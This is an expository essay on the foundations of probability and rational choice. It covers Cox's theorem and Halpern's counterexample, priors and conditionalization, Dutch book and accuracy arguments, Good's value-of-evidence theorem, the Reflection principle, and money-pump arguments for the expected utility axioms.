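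A robot might give heads a plausibility of 0.25, tails 0.25, and two heads in a row 0.0625. These numbers violate the probability axioms, but they are the squares of the usual probabilities, so taking square roots repairs them. Similarly, Ruth's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather cost her 20 cents when used as betting prices, but they are faultless on a scale where 0.6 means "as likely as not". According to Cox's theorem, a reasoner who meets his requirements is using probabilities on some scale, perhaps without knowing it.

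Not every assumption in the derivation is a matter of consistency:

| Assumption | What it is for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent claims have equal plausibility | The equations for F and S | Consistency |
| One real number per claim | Having a scale at all | Choice of representation |
| F and S need only the inputs listed | Setting up the equations | Common sense |
| F is continuous and strictly increasing | Turning F into multiplication | Part common sense, part technical |
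| The equations hold for all values | Solving them | Technical |

Consistency alone does not produce multiplication. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade describe a system in which F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. This function is associative, but no rescaling turns it into multiplication. It makes two heads in a row as plausible as one. Cox excludes it by assuming that F is twice differentiable, and later authors by assuming that F is strictly increasing. Many people find it obvious that "A and B" becomes more plausible when A given B does, though Van Horn acknowledges that some disagree.

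### Twelve outcomes that no rescaling can fix

The last row of the table caused the most trouble. The regrouping argument for F's associativity covers three numbers x, y and z only if the robot has claims with those plausibilities in succession. A robot with finitely many claims has only finitely many such triples. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that the gaps between these triples matter.

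He divides twelve possible outcomes into four groups of three and gives each outcome a weight, multiplying the weights in the later groups by enormous factors so that the heaviest group dominates any mixture. The robot's plausibilities are ordinary proportions of weight, except that when its information leaves open all three outcomes in group 4, it moves a tiny amount of weight, δ, from the first of them to the second.

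| Group | Weights | First outcome, given the first two | First two, given the group | First outcome, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must map the values in the third and fourth columns to the value in the fifth. We can use F to combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. Combining 3/5 with 5/11 first gives 3/11 by group 1, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 by group 3. Combining 5/11 with 11/19 first gives 5/19 by group 2, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 by group 4. The results differ, so F is not associative, and no rescaling can turn the robot's plausibilities into probabilities.

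Yet the robot never gives two answers to one question, because no chain of claims about the twelve outcomes has those three plausibilities in succession. It also meets the other requirements, since S(x) = 1 − x and F can be increasing and as smooth as desired. For any fixed information, its plausibilities obey the probability axioms. They break only the usual formula for conditional probability, which relates plausibilities given different information. Given group 4, the first outcome has (3 − δ)/5 of the plausibility of the first two together, but given that one of the first two occurred, its plausibility is 3/5, and the formula requires these numbers to be equal.

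### Repairs

Paul Snow objected that Cox's 1946 article explicitly assumes that the associativity equation holds for all values. Halpern conceded on a mailing list in May 1999 that he had missed this assumption. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, replied that there had therefore been no counterexample to a theorem of Cox's. But the concession may not help Cox much. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, points out that a sufficiently smooth associative function is multiplication on some scale, whatever one uses it for. Assuming associativity everywhere therefore comes close to assuming the product rule. Cox must also assume that the long equation for S holds for all values, including values that none of the robot's claims have, which Halpern finds hard to regard as natural.

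Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, the robot must have claims whose successive plausibilities fall within that margin of the three numbers. Associativity then holds arbitrarily close to every x, y and z, and the continuity of F extends it to all of them. But no robot with finitely many claims can meet this condition. Paris himself did not find it very appealing, and remarked that once one fills in the details, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". The condition is especially awkward for Jaynes, who insisted on starting from finite sets. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, judge Jaynes's proof incorrect as written, because it uses a lemma that can hold only if a certain set is infinite. They offer a substitute for density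 that does not require an infinite domain.

Van Horn defends the density condition by arguing that the robot's rules should work for any subject, since mathematics would have made little progress if each new topic had needed its own logic. He adds that even one claim about one finite subject can take infinitely many plausibilities, because the robot's information can vary. For example, if the robot knows only that a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right triangle, the plausibility that the point is on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller. Halpern objects that the condition rules out a reasoner with only finitely many grades of belief, but Van Horn questions why anyone would want such a reasoner.

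A weaker condition, which Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) call refinability in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, also blocks the counterexample. If some claim has a plausibility of 3/5 in one part of the robot's model, we must be able to add a claim with a plausibility of 3/5 in another part. So we can divide the first outcome of group 2 with a new claim that has plausibility 3/5 given that outcome. Now 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 occur in succession, and the robot derives both 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 for the same claim. Without the new claim, the robot had too few claims for this inconsistency to appear. The Dutch book argument depends less on such a condition, because a set of bets can connect claims that logic does not.

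Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, later found a derivation that does without F, S, density and real numbers. It has four requirements, each of which preserves a feature of ordinary logic:

- Replacing a statement by a logically equivalent one makes no difference.
- Defining a new symbol does not affect claims that do not mention it.
- Adding irrelevant information makes no difference.
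- If A implies B but B does not imply A, given what the robot knows, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Only one system meets all four requirements, apart from changes of scale. To find the plausibility of A given X, the robot lists every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the basic statements that makes X true. The plausibility is the share of these assignments in which A is also true. Suppose the robot knows only that Ann, Ben or both ate the last biscuit. Ann ate some in two of the three possibilities, so the probability that she did is 2/3. The last requirement also rules out a system with a finite number of grades of plausibility. In a chain of a hundred claims, each of which implies the next but not the reverse, every claim needs a different grade.

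Van Horn thinks that Halpern's counterexample wrongly allows a separate plausibility function for each subject, whereas logic has one consequence relation for all subjects. The mathematics is no longer in doubt. Cox's original assumptions about F and S are too weak to derive probability for a robot with a fixed, finite set of claims, but they suffice with Paris's condition or a suitable substitute. The remaining disagreement is about whether these added assumptions are reasonable. Halpern finds none of the ones he lists compelling, though he calls himself "a fan of probability". Refinability seems a modest demand on a robot that is supposed to reason about anything, since the robot need only be able to consider one more toss of a suitably weighted coin. The case for requiring it is weaker for an agent that will only face a fixed list of questions. Even then, the departure from probability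 might be slight, as Halpern conjectures that every system meeting Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a probabilistic one.

### One number for each claim

If every plausibility is a real number, any two claims are comparable: one is more plausible than the other, or they are equally plausible. Is it more plausible that there is life in orbit around Sirius, or that Julius Caesar disliked olives? Someone could reasonably decline to rank the two without thinking them equal. Jaynes defended comparability on pragmatic grounds, but conceded that a partial order, in which some claims have no ranking, might be a reasonable alternative. (A similar question arises about preferences.)

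Glenn Shafer, who developed the rival theory of belief functions, uses the Sirius example to argue that one number cannot represent ignorance. He describes a person's opinion with two numbers, one for how far she believes a claim and one for how far she doubts it. Both can be low when she has no evidence. A Bayesian who divides her credence equally between "life" and "no life" gives life 1/2. But if she divides it equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", life gets only 1/3.

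Van Horn replies that these answer different questions. A person who uses the three-way list already knows that life around Sirius requires a planet, and the two-way list omits this knowledge. This removes the contradiction, but not the worry that 1/2 is too definite an answer when she knows nothing about the star. The same worry arose over the stranger's coin. Van Horn's other defense is that a single number is simpler and lets the robot choose actions by maximizing expected utility. That gives an engineer a reason to prefer a single number, but it does not make a reasoner with two numbers inconsistent.

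Arnborg and Sjödin investigate how much of Cox's result holds without the assumption that plausibilities are real numbers. If plausibilities still form a single ranking, they obey the rules of probability, but some may be infinitesimal (greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number). If some claims are not comparable, then under further assumptions the robot's opinion amounts to a set of probability distributions. The robot counts A as more plausible than B only if A is more probable than B under every distribution in the set. So there may be a good argument from consistency to probability that does not assign each claim a single credence.

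Sets of distributions can also give odd results, as in an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and you have no idea who will win, so your set includes every probability for the boxer from 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin, and all your distributions give heads 0.5. Then a trustworthy witness tells you that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails. A distribution that gave the boxer 0.9 now gives heads 0.9, and one that gave him 0.2 now gives heads 0.2. Your probability for heads was exactly 0.5, and now it ranges from 0 to 1. Gelman was dissatisfied with this result. Arnborg and Sjödin accept it, which seems right if you had no opinion about the fight, since you now know that the coin landed heads only if the boxer won. A Bayesian who started with 0.5 for each fighter would still give heads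 0.5.

Van Horn's later theorem assumes only a partial order of plausibilities, but its other requirements make that order complete. They make a claim and its negation equally plausible whenever the robot's information is symmetric between the two. Someone who distinguishes ignorance from even odds would probably object to this.

### The prior and the update

Cox's theorem determines how the robot's plausibilities must be related, but not what their initial values should be. Van Horn's counting rule produces numbers, but they depend on what we write down as the robot's information. If the robot has no information about Sirius, the rule gives life there a probability of 1/2. If we add that life requires a planet, the probability falls to 1/3, and if we add that life also requires water, it falls to 1/5. Each further necessary condition makes life less probable, even though no one has observed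 Sirius.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered the same counting rule and rejected it. If the robot has seen a thousand black ravens and has no other information, the next raven is still black in half of the remaining possibilities. Carnap wrote that adopting the rule would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Van Horn answers that the robot needs more background information. For example, we can tell it that some unknown proportion of ravens is black, and describe hidden states that link this proportion to the color of each bird. It will then learn from the ravens it sees. But choosing a prior now means choosing which hidden states to describe, and the theorem does not determine which ones.

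*The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (Davis, 2013) shows how much can depend on the prior. In its example, people who do not know that all Roman Catholic priests are male look at photographs of priests picked at random from about 400,000. One prior gives a credence of 0.1 to "all priests are male", 0.1 to "all priests are female", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs of men, the credence that all priests are male is about 0.6. Another prior treats the sex of each priest as a separate toss of a fair coin. After the same eleven photographs, the credence that all the other priests are male is one half to the power of 399,989, which is practically zero.

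The coin-toss prior is absurd for priests, but it is roughly right if the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year and the question is whether all of them were boys. In that case, it would be absurd to reach 0.6 after eleven pictures. Both priors satisfy all of Cox's requirements. Davis thinks that someone who used the wrong one would be far more irrational than the people in a famous experiment who judged "A and B" more probable than A. A full prior can also be unmanageable. For twenty claims, it may contain more than a million independent numbers, and the theorem does not guarantee that a simpler one will work.

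Even erratic changes of mind can satisfy the theorem. Davis imagines someone whose credence that all priests are male rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after one photograph, stays there after a second, and drops back to 0.1 after a third. This person could have believed from the start that the experimenter would almost certainly show two photographs if the claim was true, and none if it was false.

That person is at least conditionalizing, which Cox's theorem does not require. The product rule, like Bayes' theorem, only relates plausibilities that the robot assigns at one time. If the robot later learns B and still uses the same function, it will conditionalize. Jaynes's robot does this because its designers gave it one fixed program, which people don't have. If Nora saw heads and jumped to a credence of 0.9 in the weighted coin, she could still meet all of Cox's requirements, because she would have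 switched to a different function.

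## A bettor who changes her mind: the argument for Bayesian updating

Ruth is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse, whose owner has not yet named a jockey. Her credence that the champion jockey will ride is 0.5, and her credence that Eclipse will win, given that the champion rides, is 0.8. When the owner names the champion, she adopts a credence of 0.6 that Eclipse will win. Like Nora's jump to 0.9 after seeing heads, this breaks none of the probability axioms. Conditionalization, which would require 0.8, is a further norm and needs its own argument.

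Some statisticians keep the coherence axioms without requiring Bayesian updating. Bickel (2018), in *Coherent frequentism*, derives probabilities for an unknown quantity from confidence intervals, the ranges of values that non-Bayesian statisticians report. These probabilities satisfy the same coherence axioms as a Bayesian's, even if no prior would have led to them.

### Buying at 80 cents and selling at 60

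Suppose the 0.6 was no accident. Ruth distrusts exciting news, so she planned from the start to move only that far if the champion rode. A bookie who knows her plan sells her two tickets before the announcement:

- For 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if Eclipse wins. If the champion does not ride, the bet is off and she gets her 80 cents back.
- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the champion rides.

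If the champion rides, the bookie then buys a $1 ticket on Eclipse from her for 60 cents, which cancels the one he sold her.

| | Champion rides | Champion does not ride |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on Eclipse | −0.80 + 0.60 = −0.20 | −0.80 + 0.80 = 0 |
| Bet on the jockey | −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Ruth's total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each trade is fair by the credences she has when she makes it. She could even build the 80-cent ticket out of two ordinary ones, paying 40 cents for $1 if the champion rides and Eclipse wins, and 40 cents for 80 cents if the champion does not ride. In general, if she plans to have a credence of q in H after learning E, she is sure to lose

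(P(H | E) − q) × P(E),

which here is 0.2 × 0.5. If q is higher than P(H | E), the bookie reverses the trades.

The argument comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In a 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?*, he recalled writing the paper as a course handout in 1972 because he thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller was the first to publish the argument, with Lewis's permission.

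The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Brian Skyrms's later proof of the converse, that no bookie can do this to a coherent person who conditionalizes. If Ruth planned to move to 0.8, she would sell at 80 cents what she had bought at 80 cents. More generally, any later trade at her new prices would also be fair by her old credences conditional on the news, so the proof of the earlier converse theorem covers the whole series of trades.

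The converse holds only if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Suppose Red, Blue and Green have run a race, and Ruth has a credence of 1/3 that each one won. A friend who saw the finish is about to name one loser, but never Blue. Whether she then conditionalizes on "Green lost" or "Red lost", her credence in Blue rises to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a $1 ticket on Blue from her for 33 cents before the report and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards. Her mistake was to conditionalize only on what the friend reported, when she had also learned *that he reported it*. If he picks at random between Red and Green when Blue has won, conditionalizing on his choice leaves her credence in Blue at 1/3. But Dmitri Gallow, who drew attention to the problem, suggests that some overlapping evidence may have no such remedy.

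Lewis also assumed that whatever Ruth learns is true. Suppose she and the bookie both mishear the announcement, and the champion is not riding after all. She gets her 80 cents back, but she has sold a ticket on Eclipse for 60 cents, so she finishes 50 cents ahead if Eclipse loses. Michael Rescorla removed the need for this assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). His bookie makes the later trade conditional on the champion's riding too, so a false report cancels both bets on Eclipse and Ruth still loses 10 cents.

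### Accuracy without the bookie

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, asked which updating plan a person should expect to bring her closest to the truth. They scored each plan by the accuracy of the credences it would lead to. Suppose the champion rides and we count only Ruth's credence in Eclipse. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she moves to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 if she moves to 0.6. Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalizing has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. But as Beddor noted of such arguments, the expectation is Ruth's own, and someone with the wrong model of the world can update faithfully and stay far from the truth.

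She might also be lucky, because 0.6 will have been the better credence if Eclipse loses. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, compare choosing a plan with a worse expected score to buying a lottery ticket, which may be foolish but is not inconsistent. They looked for an alternative that is certain to do better, and found one by scoring a person's present credences and her plan together.

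Each total in the table below is the Brier penalty for present credences in the three possibilities plus the penalty for the credences planned after the news. If the champion rides, Ruth's plan gives Eclipse a credence of 0.6, while the alternative gives it 0.34 / 0.51, or 2/3, as conditionalization requires.

| | Champion rides, Eclipse wins | Champion rides, Eclipse loses | Champion does not ride |
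|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's present credences | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Alternative credences | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Ruth's total penalty | 0.94 | 1.94 | 0.42 |
| Alternative's total penalty | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.40 |

The alternative does better in every column, but only because it changes Ruth's present credences as well as her plan. If she kept her credences and only raised the planned 0.6 to 0.8, her total would be 2.50 in the case where Eclipse loses with the champion riding. So the dominance argument supports requiring her credences and plan to match, but it doesn't settle which of them she should change. Greaves and Wallace take her credences as given and ask her to change the plan.

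Pettigrew and Briggs claimed that no alternative dominates a coherent person who plans to conditionalize, even weakly (by doing better in some cases and never worse). Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an exception for evidence that has a prior credence of 0. The usual formula would then divide by zero, so any plan counts as conditionalizing. Someone could plan to respond to "it is raining" by becoming certain that it is dry, and another plan would do better if it rained. Nielsen proved a slightly weaker version of the theorem that allows for this exception. Pettigrew (2020) extended the argument to evidence that might be false.

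These arguments assume that only accuracy makes credences good, which Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) doubt in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. It is also unclear how much the dominance argument has to do with time. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* points out that the theorem compares Ruth's credences with her plan, and she holds both today.

### Why free evidence is worth having

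Eclipse is the racehorse in a puzzle that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. If so, the probability that Eclipse will win given the jockey is correct, and so is the probability given the jockey, the weather and the state of the track. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second number.

I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, and his proof appears in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). Nora's $6 ticket on the second toss illustrates the proof. Each entry below is the probability of a result on the first toss multiplied by the value, in cents, of the choice after that result.

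| | First toss heads | First toss tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | +31.25 | −6.25 | +25 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Nora decides now, she has to choose a whole row. If she waits for the first toss, she can choose the best entry in each column, which gives her the 31 cents of her best policy. The best entries in each column add up to at least as much as the best row, whatever the numbers are. So free evidence never lowers expected utility, and raises it unless the same choice is best after every result. Ramsey had proved a version of this in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

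In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the proof assumes looking does not change what one is looking at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello is sure his match is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up. Nora must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she sees and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has no reason to want a free experiment, because her captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her update on the opposite of every result. As with dynamic consistency, Nora's planned choice after tails must not affect what she gets after heads. Where it does, some theorists recommend never updating at all.

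The theorem can also fail under rival theories of choice. Evidential decision theorists value an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs it, even if the act does not cause the outcome. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would take just the closed box. According to Skyrms, she would refuse an offer to look inside it first. Once she had looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and people who take both usually find the closed one empty.

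Agents without precise credences have a similar problem. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to them under the plausible existing rules for such agents. Suppose a 40-cent ticket pays $1 if the coin in Gelman's boxing example lands heads. The ticket is worth buying before the witness speaks, but a cautious person who judges bets by the worst case would turn it down afterwards. Before the witness speaks, she therefore expects to do better by not listening.

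### Plans and changes of mind

The bookie who took Ruth's 10 cents had to know before the announcement that she would move to 0.6. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookie has no such strategy against someone who has no plan. If the bookie expected 0.6 and Ruth settled on 0.9, he would have to pay her 90 cents for the cancelling ticket, and she would finish 20 cents ahead. If she has a definite credence that she will move to 0.6, however, he can cover himself with a side bet that she won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts against planning to update in any way other than the Bayesian one. The argument does not require anyone to have a plan, so it does not apply to someone who waits to see how she feels when the news arrives.

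People can also have good reasons to drop a plan. Suppose Ruth did plan to move to 0.8, but when she hears the news, it occurs to her for the first time that the champion might throw the race. She hadn't considered that possibility when she formed her earlier credences, so it would be silly to stick to 0.8 just to be consistent with them.

Even without a new idea, she may not have to follow through on her plan. Pettigrew and Briggs describe someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes his mind, and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. He would certainly have more money if he had never bought them, but he did what seemed best each time, and changing his mind was not irrational. They conclude that a person's earlier and later credences ought to match, but not that someone who had the earlier ones must now adopt the matching later ones. Adding Sarah Paul's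 principle that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened could give that stronger rule, but they consider the principle controversial.

Pettigrew has since defended an argument that does not mention plans. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), he returns to a proposal he once made with Hannes Leitgeb, having changed his mind about it and then changed it back. Once Ruth knows that the champion is riding, she ignores the possibilities in which he is not. She weighs the remaining ones by her old credences, 0.4 for a win and 0.1 for a loss, and picks the new credence x with the smallest penalty:

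0.4 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x².

The answer is 0.8. This covers someone with no plan only if she should still use her old credences as weights, and a person who has changed her mind will ask why she should.

David Christensen thinks the problem is that the bets are made at different times. He imagines shopping with his wife when his credence in rain is 25% and hers is 50%. A bookie gets him to risk $3 against $1 that it will stay dry, and gets her to risk $2 against $2 that it will rain. The couple loses $1 whether or not it rains, yet neither spouse is irrational for disagreeing with the other. Christensen sees no more reason for a person to agree with her earlier self than for spouses to agree with each other.

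Easwaran and Stern accept the comparison but draw a milder conclusion. They think a sure loss matters to any group whose members share the value at stake and can coordinate to protect it. A married couple with one bank account may sometimes have reason to agree on odds. Ruth's morning and afternoon selves nearly always share their money and can easily coordinate, so she usually has reason to conditionalize. That seems about right, and it makes conditionalization more a matter of practical good sense than of logic.

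### Spaghetti and the flying drug

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same kind of trades to argue for a principle he called Reflection:

P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r.

Ruth's original plan violates it. Her later credence in Eclipse will be 0.6 only if the champion is riding, and her credence in Eclipse today, given that the champion is riding, is 0.8. The bookie made his 10 cents from this mismatch. He could make the same profit from someone who expected to end up at 0.6 for any other reason, even through no fault of their own.

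In William Talbott's example, a woman ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it today. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, her credence that she ate it last night will be 0.1. Reflection would require her to doubt it now. In Christensen's example, a man has just taken a drug whose only effect is to make him believe in an hour that he can fly. Reflection would require him to believe now that he will be able to.

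A bookie can profit from both of them. If the woman is sure she will forget, he can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti for 99 cents today and buy it back for 10 cents next year. She loses 89 cents whatever she ate. Yet 0.99 is plainly the right credence for her today.

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period when his mind would not work properly. He defended a more general principle, this time without Dutch books, and argued that anyone who conditionalizes must satisfy Reflection. Jonathan Weisberg replied that this follows only if she is *certain* that she will conditionalize and will know her own credences when she does. The woman who ate spaghetti is certain that she will not conditionalize, because forgetting is not conditionalizing. Skyrms uses a condition much like Reflection to pick out the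 changes of belief that a person regards as learning, and he shows that Good's theorem holds for all of them. On that reading, the principle describes when to trust one's future self, so we should expect it to fail for someone who has just swallowed a drug.

The bookie's 89 cents is still a problem. If a sure loss does not count against the woman, it is hard to see why it should count against Ruth. Christensen accepts this and rejects both arguments. Others have tried to keep Lewis's argument while dropping van Fraassen's.

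R. A. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, in which a person only suspects that she is incoherent. Briggs's test for incoherence is whether the bets against her lose her money in every possible world. Bets against someone who plans not to conditionalize do. Bets against someone who violates Reflection lose in the worlds where she has her actual credences, but not in some worlds where her beliefs are different. Anna Mahtani objected in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that this test is too strict and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Her own later test requires a loss under every interpretation. By that test, the bets don't show that the spaghetti eater is incoherent, because "my credence will be 0.1" could have meant something else. But the test also leaves Lewis's argument in doubt, and Joel Pust argued in 2021 that, on a better account of logical form, it counts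 violations of Reflection as incoherent after all.

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, points out that to carry out van Fraassen's strategy, the bookie must identify the woman's credence a year from now without any chance of error. If he wrongly thinks that she still remembers the spaghetti, he will not offer to buy the ticket back, and she will collect $1 on a ticket that cost her 99 cents, so her loss is not certain. Lewis's bookie needs to know Ruth's plan, but with Rescorla's repair he does not have to be right about the news, as long as he and Ruth hear the same thing. Rescorla also shows that no one can make a book against a coherent person who conditionalizes, even if she violates Reflection. For example, she might violate it because she wrongly suspects that there is a drug in her coffee, and still conditionalize.

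This is the most convincing attempt to separate the two principles, because it does not depend on a disputed account of what sentences mean. But Rescorla's theorem covers people who conditionalize, and he sets memory loss aside. The woman who will forget is still exposed to a bookie who happens to guess that she will. Rescorla also does not claim that Lewis's argument succeeds, only that it does not generalize to Reflection.

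Simon Huttegger gives up the search for a difference and accepts Reflection as an ideal of consistency, but he adds that in bad circumstances the most rational course may be to fall short of it. The woman could remove the mismatch this morning by lowering her credence that she ate spaghetti to 0.1. But this would make her consistent with a future self who knows less than she does, so she would do better to write down what she ate.

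## A trader who swaps in circles: money pumps and complete preferences

In 1955, a university offers Clara a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the job pays so much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because the title is better and the pay is only a little lower. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean, who knows her preferences, charges her $20 to switch from full to assistant professor, another $20 to switch to associate, and another $20 to switch back to full. Clara now has the job she started with and $60 less, and she would still pay to become an assistant professor.

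Clara is a money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original story in 1955, and Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defense of expected utility theory. Unlike Ruth, who lost money because her credences were incoherent, Clara may have coherent credences but loses money because her preferences run in a circle.

### The axioms and what they deliver

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known axioms for preferences. In the version Gustafsson defends, they apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes:

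- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when both lotteries otherwise give her Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between them is worse than Y.

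An agent obeys these axioms exactly when we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This result, called a representation theorem, does not show that she calculates expected utilities. It also does not show that people who violate the axioms will lose anything, because it does not concern trades or losses.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both credences and utilities from preferences. If Clara prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it stays dry, she must think rain more likely. If she makes enough such comparisons and her preferences obey Savage's axioms, only one set of credences fits her choices. Her choices then also determine her utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

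### Clara looks ahead

Clara lost $60 only because she never thought beyond the next offer. Suppose she knows that the dean will make only those three offers. If she reaches the last one, she will pay to become a full professor again. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her where she began, but $60 poorer, and she would rather stop as an assistant professor. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a job she prefers to her original one.

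But the dean can trap her by asking for money at the start. This time he makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays him $20 and remains a full professor.
2. She becomes an associate professor.
3. She becomes an assistant professor.

Clara would accept offer 3 if she reached it, so refusing offer 2 would make her an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate professor, so she would accept offer 2. Her choice at offer 1 is therefore between a full professorship that costs her $20 and an associate professorship. She pays the $20, although she could have kept her job for free by refusing all three offers.

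An earlier pump worked on people who look ahead, but only if they trusted themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption by making every recommended choice end the dealings. Clara then needs to trust herself only at points she could reach by choosing rationally.

Gustafsson assumes that a set of preferences that would force someone into irrationality in *some* possible situation is irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. He therefore does not need to claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. Anyone who thought that Ruth should first consider how likely she is to meet a bookie will probably reject his assumption.

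### Coffee, lotteries and candy bars

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that Clara's circle is only one way to violate transitivity. Suppose she cannot taste the difference one lump of sugar makes to her coffee but can taste a difference of two. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. The dean's scheme fails because she would not pay to move between cups that taste the same to her. Gustafsson solves this by offering her tickets whose outcomes depend on the roll of a die.

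| Die | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| 3 or 4 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| 5 or 6 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Ticket A is at least as good as ticket B whatever the die shows, and better on a 1 or 2, so she should prefer A. By the same reasoning, she should prefer B to C and C to A. Her preferences now run in a circle, and the dean can pump her again. They are also strange because all three tickets give her the same chance of each cup.

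To test independence, suppose Clara prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference implies that $3 million is worth less than twice as much to her as $1 million, while her second implies that it is worth more than twice as much.

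Clara owns a ticket that pays nothing if a die lands on 5 or 6, and otherwise gives her a coin toss for $3 million. A dealer tells her that if she reaches the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million in place of it. Clara knows she would accept, so his offer turns her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the original gamble, so she pays the dealer $100 to withdraw the offer. She could have kept that gamble for free by ignoring him.

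Gustafsson uses a similar pump against the preferences in the paradoxes of Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, the best-known objections to independence. But the representation theorem requires a stronger form of independence than this pump supports. His argument for the stronger form assumes completeness and transitivity.

For continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose Clara prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death to get a second bar. If she would pay a penny for the second bar, she would also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death that came with it. Someone who sells her this protection nearly always gets the penny for nothing. But the penny does remove a small risk of death, so her loss is not certain, and Gustafsson concedes that the principle behind this argument may be less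 plausible than the ban on sure losses.

### Resolute choice

In all of these pumps, Clara does at each step whatever she then prefers. She could instead be resolute and stick to her original plan, an approach that *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* traces to Edward McClennen's work of 1990. A resolute Clara decides to refuse everything the dean offers. When he gets to the assistant professorship, she turns it down although she would like to have it, and she keeps both her job and her money. (Updateless agents, who fix their whole policy by their prior, have a similar attitude to plans.)

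Gustafsson asks how Clara sticks to her plan. If she acts against her preferences, he considers her irrational at that moment, because those preferences already reflect everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that they no longer run in a circle, she has escaped by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she has an option that the original problem did not include, and the dean could make that option expensive. Gustafsson thinks it would also be irrational for her to care about sticking to plans for its own sake, since her reasons for making the plan no longer apply once she reaches the last offer.

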